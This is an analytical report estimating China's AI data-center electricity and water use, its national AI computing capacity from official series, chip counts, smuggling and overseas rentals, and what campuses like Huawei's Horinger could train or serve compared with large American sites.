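Rystad classifies data centers by building and says facilities for AI and high-performance computing, which includes scientific supercomputers, make up 39% of installed capacity in 2026 and will reach 48% by 2030. The 2026 share works out to about 15.6 GW by the end of the year. The share of capacity would equal the share of electricity only if AI halls were as full and as busy as the others.

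An estimate based on chips gives a lower and wider range. China's official total for AI computing at the end of March 2026 equals about 1.9 million H100e. If all the chips had the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, they would need 4 GW of IT power. At the ratio for Zhangbei, which has H20s, they would need 10 GW. With a PUE of 1.3 and a load factor of 0.7, they would use 32 to 80 TWh a year, or 21 to 54% of the roughly 148 TWh that Rystad's growth rate implies for 2026. The share would be lower if the true national total were closer to 200 TWh.

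The chips would need at most 13 GW of facility power, less than the capacity Rystad assigns to AI and scientific computing. Some of that capacity is presumably in data halls that don't have their chips yet.

Figures for individual cities are more useful because they come from meters. Ulanqab's internet data services used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average of 920 MW. The city's 460,000 operating racks would have a capacity of 1,150 MW if each were a standard 2.5 kW rack. With a PUE of 1.2, the servers would have averaged 67% of that capacity. The rack count is from October and the electricity figure is from earlier in the year, but the comparison suggests that most of the racks the city counts as operating are in use.

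Little is known about AI's share of this electricity. Ulanqab's official AI computing capacity is about 170,000 H100e. If all of it came from Ascend 910Cs, those chips would account for only about 30% of the power its servers used, but if it all came from H20s, the share would be about 80%.

Data centers in Gui'an used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 41%, according to CCTV's *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). That is an average of 460 MW. Huawei's claim of 160,000 cards there is therefore possible, since the cards would use about 200 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.7. CCTV also reports that AI makes up 98% of Guizhou's computing, but that share is measured in operations per second and is a poor guide to electricity use.

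### Grid power, coal and dedicated lines

Chinese data centers get their power mainly from the public grid, and much of it comes from coal. According to Yuan, writing in April 2025, coal supplied about 60% of China's electricity and about 70% in the east, where most data centers were. Wind and solar made up nearly 48% of the country's generating capacity by March 2026, but they supply a much smaller share of its electricity because they often run far below full power.

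Inner Mongolia has some of China's largest wind and solar farms, as well as much of its coal. The share of its wind and solar power that is wasted is among the highest in the country. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) argues that the Chinese government wants data centers to use this surplus power. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers, which the previous plan did not mention.

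One of the first such projects is in Ulanqab, where a 16 km line connects a data center run by Centrin Data, also known as Zhongjin Data, to the company's 200 MW of wind turbines and 100 MW of solar panels. The company expects to use 848 GWh a year from them, an average of 97 MW. Its battery can deliver 45 MW for four hours, which can cover a short dip in the wind, but on a calm night the data center needs the grid. Zhang reports that the dedicated line works alongside the public grid.

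A larger project in Zhongwei began in May 2026 with a 500 MW solar farm. It should generate about 970 GWh a year, according to The Next Web (2026), and the data centers there are expected to need 2,290 GWh. The solar farm would therefore generate 42% as much electricity as the data centers use. But the data centers would draw an average of about 260 MW day and night, while the solar farm can produce almost twice that at noon and nothing after dark. Without a very large battery, some of the midday power would have to go elsewhere, and the data centers would get less than 42% of their electricity directly from the solar farm.

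A 1.5 GW wind farm that was due for full connection in September would raise annual generation to 4,300 GWh, almost twice the expected demand. The data centers would still run on grid power on calm nights.

### Testing the green claims

A company can count electricity as green in several ways. A direct line provides the strongest evidence, since a meter on it records how much power arrived and when. In green power trading, the company buys electricity from a particular wind or solar farm, but the power travels through the public grid and mixes with power from other sources. The company can also use ordinary grid power and buy certificates, each of which represents 1,000 kWh of renewable electricity generated somewhere in China. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, certificates are the most common method.

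Companies usually add up their green electricity over a year, so a data center can reach 100% by buying extra wind power in the spring, even if it runs partly on coal in the summer. Hourly figures would show the coal use, but the companies in Inner Mongolia give annual percentages.

Alibaba says 90% of the electricity used by its Ulanqab data center is green power, compared with 73.6% across its Chinese sites. It doesn't say how much of the 90% comes from local supply, trading or certificates. The figure is plausible as an annual total, because Zhao and colleagues give a local green power ratio of 67% in Ulanqab, so Alibaba might need to add only about 23 percentage points through trading or certificates. Renewables are much less likely to supply 90% of the power in every hour, which would require a huge battery or a grid with very little coal.

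Several other sites report using about 80% green power. UCloud claims about that share in Ulanqab, and a local official said data centers in Horinger New Area use more than 80%, according to *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (Yuan and Guo, 2026). New data centers in the hubs must use at least 80% green power, so these figures may show only that the operators meet the rule.

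Envision makes a stronger claim about its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, that dedicated wind and solar farms, power lines and batteries supply the whole site, with no conventional grid connection (OneStop ESG, *Envision's 2GW AI Data Centre in China Runs Entirely on Renewables*). If this is literally true, Envision should be able to demonstrate it easily. The first phase has 120 MW of IT power and would draw about 100 MW on average, at a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.7. To run for 24 hours with hardly any wind or sun, it would need about 2,400 megawatt-hours of storage, 13 times the capacity of Centrin's battery.

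OneStop ESG mentions "large-scale" storage but doesn't give its size. The claim would be easy to meet on an annual basis, because 2 GW of wind turbines would generate more than six times as much electricity as the first phase uses. Until Envision publishes the size of its batteries or hourly meter readings, it is safer to assume the claim refers to annual totals.

### Limits of local grids

AI is unlikely to cause a nationwide electricity shortage in China. An energy official expects national demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). Data centers would account for about 33 TWh of that annual growth, or 5 to 6%, under Rystad's forecast, and about a fifth under Wood Mackenzie's higher forecast.

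Data centers strain the grid more in the cities that have the most of them. In Datong, the computing industry used more than 6 TWh in 2025, overtaking the coal industry, and now accounts for 26% of the local grid's load. In Zhangjiakou, data centers use almost 30% of the city's electricity. Gui'an's power company had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity.

A large data center takes 8 to 24 months to build, but planning, approving and building a substation takes three to five years. Grid companies can't tell how much of its connection capacity a new data center will use. They may pay for equipment that stands idle if they build for full use, but if they wait until the demand is certain, the chips may arrive before there is power to run them. Wood Mackenzie expects local grid limits to push some new sites out of the hubs and into other areas with plenty of wind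 and sun.

AI servers are also hard to supply with power because their load changes so fast. When thousands of chips in a training run pause to exchange results, the site's power draw can drop and then jump back. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of the rated server load within a second. Batteries at the data center can smooth these swings, which is another reason to install them even where the grid is reliable.

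A sudden disconnection is more dangerous. In July 2024, a small voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of load within seconds. Northern Hebei could be vulnerable to a similar loss of load because it has large data center clusters and renewables make up more than 81% of its generating capacity.

Moving computing work between cities could relieve a strained grid. In December 2025, Shanghai's grid company and China Telecom moved inference jobs from 104 AI processors to Fujian province within three minutes, without interrupting service. This cut Shanghai's power demand by 50 kilowatts. The method worked, but the reduction would have to be about a thousand times larger to be useful to a city.

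### Water in Inner Mongolia

Cooling a data center by evaporating water saves electricity, but Ulanqab is short of water. The city has 484 cubic meters of water resources per person, less than a quarter of the national average, according to the column on Huxiu. Shangdu county, part of the city, has sealed 2,008 wells since 2020 to reduce groundwater pumping by about 20 million cubic meters a year. In March 2026 the regional government began a campaign against illegal water use, including by industry.

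A data center's water use depends mostly on its type of cooling. Alibaba reports 0.205 liters per kilowatt-hour for its air-cooled data centers and 1.799 for those with evaporative cooling. Under Chinese standards, the evaporative figure falls in the "poor" grade, the third.

| Data centers, at a load factor of 0.7 unless noted | Air cooling | Evaporative cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One 170 MW site | 0.2 million m³ a year | 1.9 million m³ a year |
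| All of Ulanqab, at the rate of early 2026 | 1.4 million m³ a year | 12 million m³ a year |
| One additional gigawatt | 1.3 million m³ a year | 11 million m³ a year |

These figures apply Alibaba's rates to the servers' energy use, assuming a PUE of 1.2 for Ulanqab. The values in the evaporative column are probably too high for Inner Mongolia, where cold outdoor air can do much of the cooling for most of the year.

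Even 12 million cubic meters would be only about 1.5% of Ulanqab's water resources, so the column's claim that data centers are taking water from sheep is hard to support for the city as a whole. But a few large campuses drawing on the same overused aquifer could greatly affect nearby herders. Twelve million cubic meters is also 60% of what Shangdu saved by sealing its wells, and data centers drawing several more gigawatts may be built.

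UCloud uses air-cooled chillers in Ulanqab partly to save water. Huawei's Horinger campus, by contrast, has evaporative cooling towers, and the company doesn't publish a standard environmental report with its water use. Tencent reports using more than 12 million metric tons of water across the whole company in 2025 but doesn't say how much came from dry regions. For most campuses, the cooling equipment visible in satellite images is a better guide to water use than anything the owner has published.

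## Adding up national computing capacity

China had about 2.6 million H100e of AI computing at the end of September 2026, if the official total is right and counts 16-bit operations. Adding up the chips that China has bought, made and smuggled gives a similar total for the end of 2025. The three measured campuses hold 9% of the official total, so most of the chips are at locations that aren't publicly known. These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could raise the total by more than half.

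### The official series

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announces China's AI computing capacity, which it calls "intelligent computing" capacity, every few months. The latest figure, reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. The earlier figures in the table come from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (China Daily, 2026), *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) and *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Xinhua, 2026).

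| Date | Official AI computing | Equivalent at dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.80 million H100e |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 EFLOPS (calculated from the growth rate) | 1.06 million H100e |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.61 million H100e |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.90 million H100e |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21 million H100e |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.62 million H100e |

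The conversion uses the H100's 16-bit rate, which is half its 8-bit rate. For June 2025:

1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 2 = 9.895 × 10^14 operations per second per H100

788 × 10^18 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 796,000 H100e

In August 2026, Xinhua reported 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity for Inner Mongolia, or about 367,000 H100e by the same division. The division works with 16-bit figures even though H100e is an 8-bit measure, because most AI chips run twice as fast at half the precision.

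The conversion assumes that every operator reported dense 16-bit operations. CGTN labeled the March 2026 total FP16, but the other announcements don't specify the number format. If operators instead reported the doubled rates that vendors quote for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, the real total would be half as large.

Older totals aren't comparable with these because they almost certainly count 32-bit operations (FP32). Hanso gives the government's target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at FP32, which is in line with the older figures. A Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, put China's total computing capacity at 135 EFLOPS in 2020. By the end of 2024 the total was 280 EFLOPS, including 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later, the figure for AI alone was 788 EFLOPS.

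Counting operations at 16 bits instead of 32 could produce most of that ninefold jump without any new chips. An H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 32, and an H20 about 3.4 times as many, so a mixture of the two could easily give a factor of nine. China was also adding chips in those six months, but we can't tell how many from the two totals.

The headline in The Star comes from a similar mismatch. The official total for March 2026 is more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers. But the list ranks machines by a test of 64-bit arithmetic, and owners choose whether to enter them. Most AI clusters, in China or elsewhere, never appear on it, so the gap isn't evidence of a secret stock of chips.

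### What the official total counts

The ministry has direct data on only part of the capacity it reports. According to CGTN, a national monitoring platform had connected 73% of it by spring 2026 (1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops). For the rest, the ministry presumably relies on figures from companies and local governments, which have reasons to report high numbers.

Those reports could count the same chips twice, for example if Chongqing and Xinjiang both report the servers in Xinjiang that Chongqing uses. The ministry may remove such duplicates, but its announcements don't list sites, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

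The total could also include unused capacity. The ministry put the utilization rate of computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, but it didn't say whether that refers to racks or chips, or what the rate is for AI alone.

New chips alone don't seem to explain the growth in late 2025. Between September and December, the total rose by 536 EFLOPS, or about 540,000 H100e. That is more than the computing capacity of all the Ascend 910Cs Huawei had sold by then, according to ChinaTalk's figures below. The ministry may have added sites it had previously missed, or operators may have caught up on their reporting at the end of the year. Since then, the total has risen by 290 to 410 EFLOPS a quarter.

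A vice president of a state research institute forecasts that capacity will reach nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, according to *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (刘, 2026). That implies growth of about 37% a year, much slower than growth so far.

### Counting chips

Chip counts are based on sales rather than on individual data centers. The most detailed public count is in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the chips from each source and converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e).

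| Source of chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Subtotal in China | 1.82 million H100e | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk calls the range for the total a 90% interval, but its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. Unless their errors are strongly related, the four estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high, so a proper 90% interval would be narrower.

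Legal imports are the most certain part of the total, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which make up three-quarters of the legally imported chips but less than half of their computing capacity. About 116,000 H800s, sold over a single year, provide a quarter of that capacity.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the computing from domestic chips, with about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold about 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each add 25,000 to 45,000 H100e. ChinaTalk uses the chips' rated speeds and says it is still unclear how well Huawei's hardware performs in practice.

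Epoch AI's ownership data give a smaller total for China because they cover only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon, through the end of 2025. They leave out T-Head, Cambricon and the other small Chinese brands, and the main count also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing in China, at least by rated speed.

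Epoch AI's separate work on smuggling implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts 1.36 million from the same two sources. Its count includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese brands, which could explain the whole difference.

Legal H200 sales have added little to China's computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have more than doubled the country's total. But only about 40,000 have reached the mainland, according to a November estimate in the newsletter The Substrate (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

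### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that investigators and journalists have found and then guess at how many they missed.

| Study | Period | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 H100e | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

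The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk counted these as 140,000 H100e, assuming that smugglers mostly move the best chips available. The table shows a lower figure because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s.

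Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it adds up chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, discounts allegations that may be wrong, and scales up for undetected cases. Its median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but the rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller, as CNAS did. The first method gives 530,000 H100e, the second gives 700,000, and averaging the simulations gives 660,000.

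The two methods aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI's result is also higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It believes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of known diversions. The larger involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. According to Grunewald, the Bangkok company that reportedly received them would have needed over 100 MW of data center capacity to run them, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. It therefore seems unlikely that the servers stayed there.

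The second case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, is weaker. Nvidia's auditors initially couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without these chips, Epoch AI's list would shrink to about 171,000 H100e.

Other evidence points to more smuggling than Epoch AI estimated in April. Two people told The Information about a separate set of shipments that took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, though it is unclear how many of those were Megaspeed's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that is IT power, it would equal 1.0 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s. Either figure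 is well above Epoch AI's median, but the paper's estimate also covers most of an additional year.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e.

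Such gaps also have innocent causes. China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through a third country would therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If it consisted entirely of eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, it would amount to about 550,000 H100e.

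### How well the totals agree

The best date for a comparison is the end of 2025, when the chip counts stop.

| Method | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official total | 1.61 million H100e | 2.62 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | 1.82 million H100e | |
| Epoch AI, including smuggled chips | about 1.9 million H100e | |
| Three measured campuses | 158,000 H100e | 236,000 H100e |

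The chip counts should be somewhat higher than the official total because they include chips that are in warehouses, on their way to a data center or broken. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's chips take about four months to go into use, so many of those sold in late 2025 weren't running by December. The counts are 13 to 18% higher than the official total, which is about the difference one would expect and may be a little small.

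The agreement is also some evidence about smuggling. Legal and domestic chips come to only 1.36 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count, 250,000 short of the official total. Smuggled chips or double counting could explain the gap. Epoch AI's upper bound of 1.6 million smuggled H100e is harder to reconcile with the official total, because China would then have had about 3 million H100e, nearly twice as much. Operators might hide smuggled chips from the ministry, but they have less reason to because selling them isn't illegal in China.

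The growth since then is plausible only if the chips came from several sources. The official total rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March, 257,000 more than in ChinaTalk's count. If Huawei normally sells that many in a quarter, three quarters of sales would provide about 590,000 H100e. The H200s add 40,000. The remaining 380,000 or so would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and chips that owners bought in 2025 but installed later, unless the ministry is overcounting.

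The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses a different method, working backward from the computing that Chinese models need. Serving users and training new models would require at least 558,000 H100e. If Chinese companies use only 20% of their stock at any time, as the article assumes, the total is 2.8 million H100e, the same as the count of chips that includes those rented abroad.

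ChinaTalk treats the match between the two estimates as a sign that both are roughly right, but the match depends almost entirely on the 20% utilization figure. At 30% utilization the total would be 1.9 million, and at 40% it would be 1.4 million. The demand-side figure is more useful as a minimum.

### Chips with no known address

Zhangbei, Bayin and Horinger together have an estimated 236,000 H100e, 9% of the official total for September 2026. Adding about 80,000 for Huawei's campus in Wuhu would raise the share to 12%. The remaining 2.3 million or so would be at sites that nobody has publicly measured.

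Part of this must be at other large sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September, according to 刘. If the three measured campuses are among them, the other 49 would need to average about 49,000 H100e each to account for everything else, or 60% of Horinger's estimated capacity. An average that high seems unlikely, because Cottier and Bye found only two campuses likely to match Horinger when they searched the main hubs. A large share of the chips is probably in smaller data centers, including leased halls in eastern cities.

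Some of these chips may have changed hands several times. Grunewald cites financing documents in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a firm owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a search for large campuses or a list of the big cloud companies' data centers would miss the servers.

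### Testing the total for Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia is the best place to test an official figure, because it has two of the measured campuses. Bayin and Horinger have an estimated 204,000 H100e. The region's 363,000 petaflops would be:

- 5.4 million H100e if they were 32-bit operations, which is far more than the whole country has
- 367,000 H100e if they were 16-bit
- 183,000 H100e if they were 8-bit, which is less than the estimate for the two campuses alone

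Only the 16-bit reading fits, which is good evidence that the regional figure uses the same format as CGTN's national one.

If the region's computing capacity is measured at 16-bit precision and 94% of it is for AI, as officials reported in May, the region would have about 346,000 H100e of AI computing. Bayin and Horinger would account for 59%, leaving 142,000 H100e for Alibaba, ByteDance, the telecom operators, Envision's new campus and all other operators. That is possible, especially if Alibaba mostly uses H20s there, but it isn't much for a region with so many data centers.

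Electricity use in Ulanqab is another reason to think the estimate for Bayin is too high. At that estimate, the campus would have over 70% of the city's official AI computing, but at a load factor of 0.7 its servers would use only about a fifth of the power that all the city's servers used in early 2026. Many of the city's other servers are ordinary servers or H20s, which would explain some of the difference. If Bayin has 81,000 H100e, the lower estimate based on Horinger's assumptions, the rest of the region would have 184,000.

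The official figure for Inner Mongolia looks, if anything, low rather than inflated. This makes the national total more credible, although local governments elsewhere may report their capacity less carefully.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can use chips that never enter China by renting them from a cloud provider. For example, its engineers in Beijing can send work over the internet to the provider's Nvidia servers in Malaysia. A count of sites in China leaves out these chips because they are in another country. Ownership data also leave them out because they belong to the provider.

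Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the center of this business. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100e depends most on a cluster there that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, sites in America and Europe, and a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk calls this part "the mother of all uncertainties" and gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

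The potential supply is much larger. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that about 9 million H100e are available to rent worldwide. She argues that China could already be increasing its total by over 60% by renting even a modest share of American-owned cloud computing. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing, and ChinaTalk's central estimates put the share at 52%.

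Chinese companies may be unable to use the rented chips for large training runs because Chinese rules restrict sending user data abroad, as a reader's comment on a ChinaTalk article suggests. The article itself has the same doubt but attributes it to network delay. That reason is probably wrong, since developers can train models on distant chips.

These estimates may soon be out of date. In August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department was studying how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The November 19 rule then required licenses for large rentals. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying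 to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so most of the effect on Chinese customers is still to come.

### China's share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips the country made itself, compared with 72% in the United States. The estimate uses customs records to work out where chips went, so it should include some smuggled chips that are missing from the ownership data, as long as they were declared as servers when they entered China.

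ChinaTalk's figures give nearly the same answer. Its estimate of 1.82 million H100e in China would be 9% of a world total of 20 million. Adding the rented chips raises this to 14%, but those chips also count toward the totals of the countries they are in. Unless they are subtracted there, the countries' shares will add up to more than 100%.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2, 2026, compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimates that strict enforcement of the export rules would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing in 2027 from 6 to 12. At a ratio of 6, the Chinese share would be a sixth of the American share, or 12% of the world total, which is between ChinaTalk's two figures.

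The older estimate of about 15% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025. Its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The two studies also measured different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not good evidence of a decline.

Other signs suggest that China's share is falling, however. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it kept growing at that rate after the end of 2025, it doubled by September 2026, while China's official total rose by 63%. China's share would have fallen from about 8% to about 6%, not counting rented chips. Both shares are lower than Epoch AI's figure of 10%, partly because the official total leaves out chips that aren't yet installed.

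## What the capacity allows in training and inference

Huawei's Horinger campus could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in four months under favorable assumptions, or in almost a year under more realistic ones. The largest American sites could do it in about nine days. The gap matters less for inference, where one Chinese campus could serve a very large number of users.

### How large a model Horinger could train

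A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

Training operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. Chips lose the rest mostly while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak at 1.60 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. For 100 days at 30% utilization:

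1.60 × 10^20 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 operations

Huawei reported the 30% figure for training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, and Tech Buzz China also uses it for much larger clusters. The total is still an upper limit, because most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, which would probably have to train with 16-bit numbers at half the speed, and because failures and restarts take time. Tech Buzz China assumes that a big Ascend cluster makes progress during 40 to 75% of the days it runs. With 16-bit numbers and progress during 75% of the days, 100 days at Horinger would yield about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

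The table compares both rates with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has a peak of 2.20 × 10^21, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Training run | Estimated operations | Horinger, ceiling | Horinger, realistic | Colossus 2, 8-bit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2 days | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6 days | 15 days | 10 hours |
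| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 36 days | 96 days | 3 days |
| xAI Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 121 days | 322 days | 9 days |
| Leading models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 313 days | 836 days | 23 days |

Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the 2026 figure, which comes from a forum post, is less certain still. The post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, says the figure probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The real 2026 figure could be higher. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that trend would reach about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026.

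The two Chinese models need far less because each uses only a small part of itself at a time. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but only about 48 billion are active for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so with 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used for K3, so Tech Buzz China assumes the same 35 trillion tokens.

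Developers also use most of their computing for experiments, smaller test models and later stages of training. Tech Buzz China thinks the final run may be a fifth of the total or less. If one developer had all of Horinger for a year and used a fifth of that time for the final run, it could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that run at the realistic rate. That is somewhat less than the estimate for Claude Opus 4, but several times what K3 probably took.

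All of this assumes that the chips in three separate buildings work on a single model, which is unlikely because Huawei sells computing to many customers.

### How many tokens it could generate

In Huawei's CloudMatrix tests with DeepSeek's R1 model, each 910C processed 5,655 tokens of prompts per second, or generated 1,943 tokens of answers. If users send four tokens of prompt for every token of answer, each answer token takes:

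1 ÷ 1,943 + 4 ÷ 5,655 ≈ 0.00122 seconds of one chip's time

A chip can therefore generate about 820 answer tokens per second while also reading the prompts. Horinger has an estimated 104,700 of these chips, so at full load the campus could generate 7.4 trillion answer tokens and read 30 trillion prompt tokens a day. Demand falls at night, so half of that is more realistic, which would be enough for 3.7 billion 1,000-token answers a day.

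Tech Buzz China's calculations suggest that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model, counting both prompts and answers, or 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash. These figures are modeled, not measured. At Horinger's scale, the V4 Pro estimate rises to 20 to 31 trillion tokens a day, close to the 19 trillion that the R1 measurement gives at half load.

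DeepSeek's own demand, excluding its free chat service, is probably 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, according to the same article. A single campus the size of Horinger could handle at least twice that.

### Comparison with the largest American sites

| Site | Date of estimate | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
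| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | August 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin | October 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Huawei Wuhu | November 2026 | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 270 |
| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | July 2026 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |
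| Envision Galaxy | November 2026 | 118 MW | 48,000 H100e | 410 |

The estimates for Wuhu and Galaxy come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but left its power estimate almost unchanged. It had assumed that the campus used only 910Cs, and now assumes a mixture of 910Bs, 910Cs, 950PRs and Nvidia H20s. Wuhu therefore has more power than Horinger but only two-thirds of its computing.

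Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in August, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about 5% of Colossus 2's latest figure. In August, Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and got 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. It therefore had 14 times the computing capacity, and the size of the site explains more of that gap than the quality of the chips.

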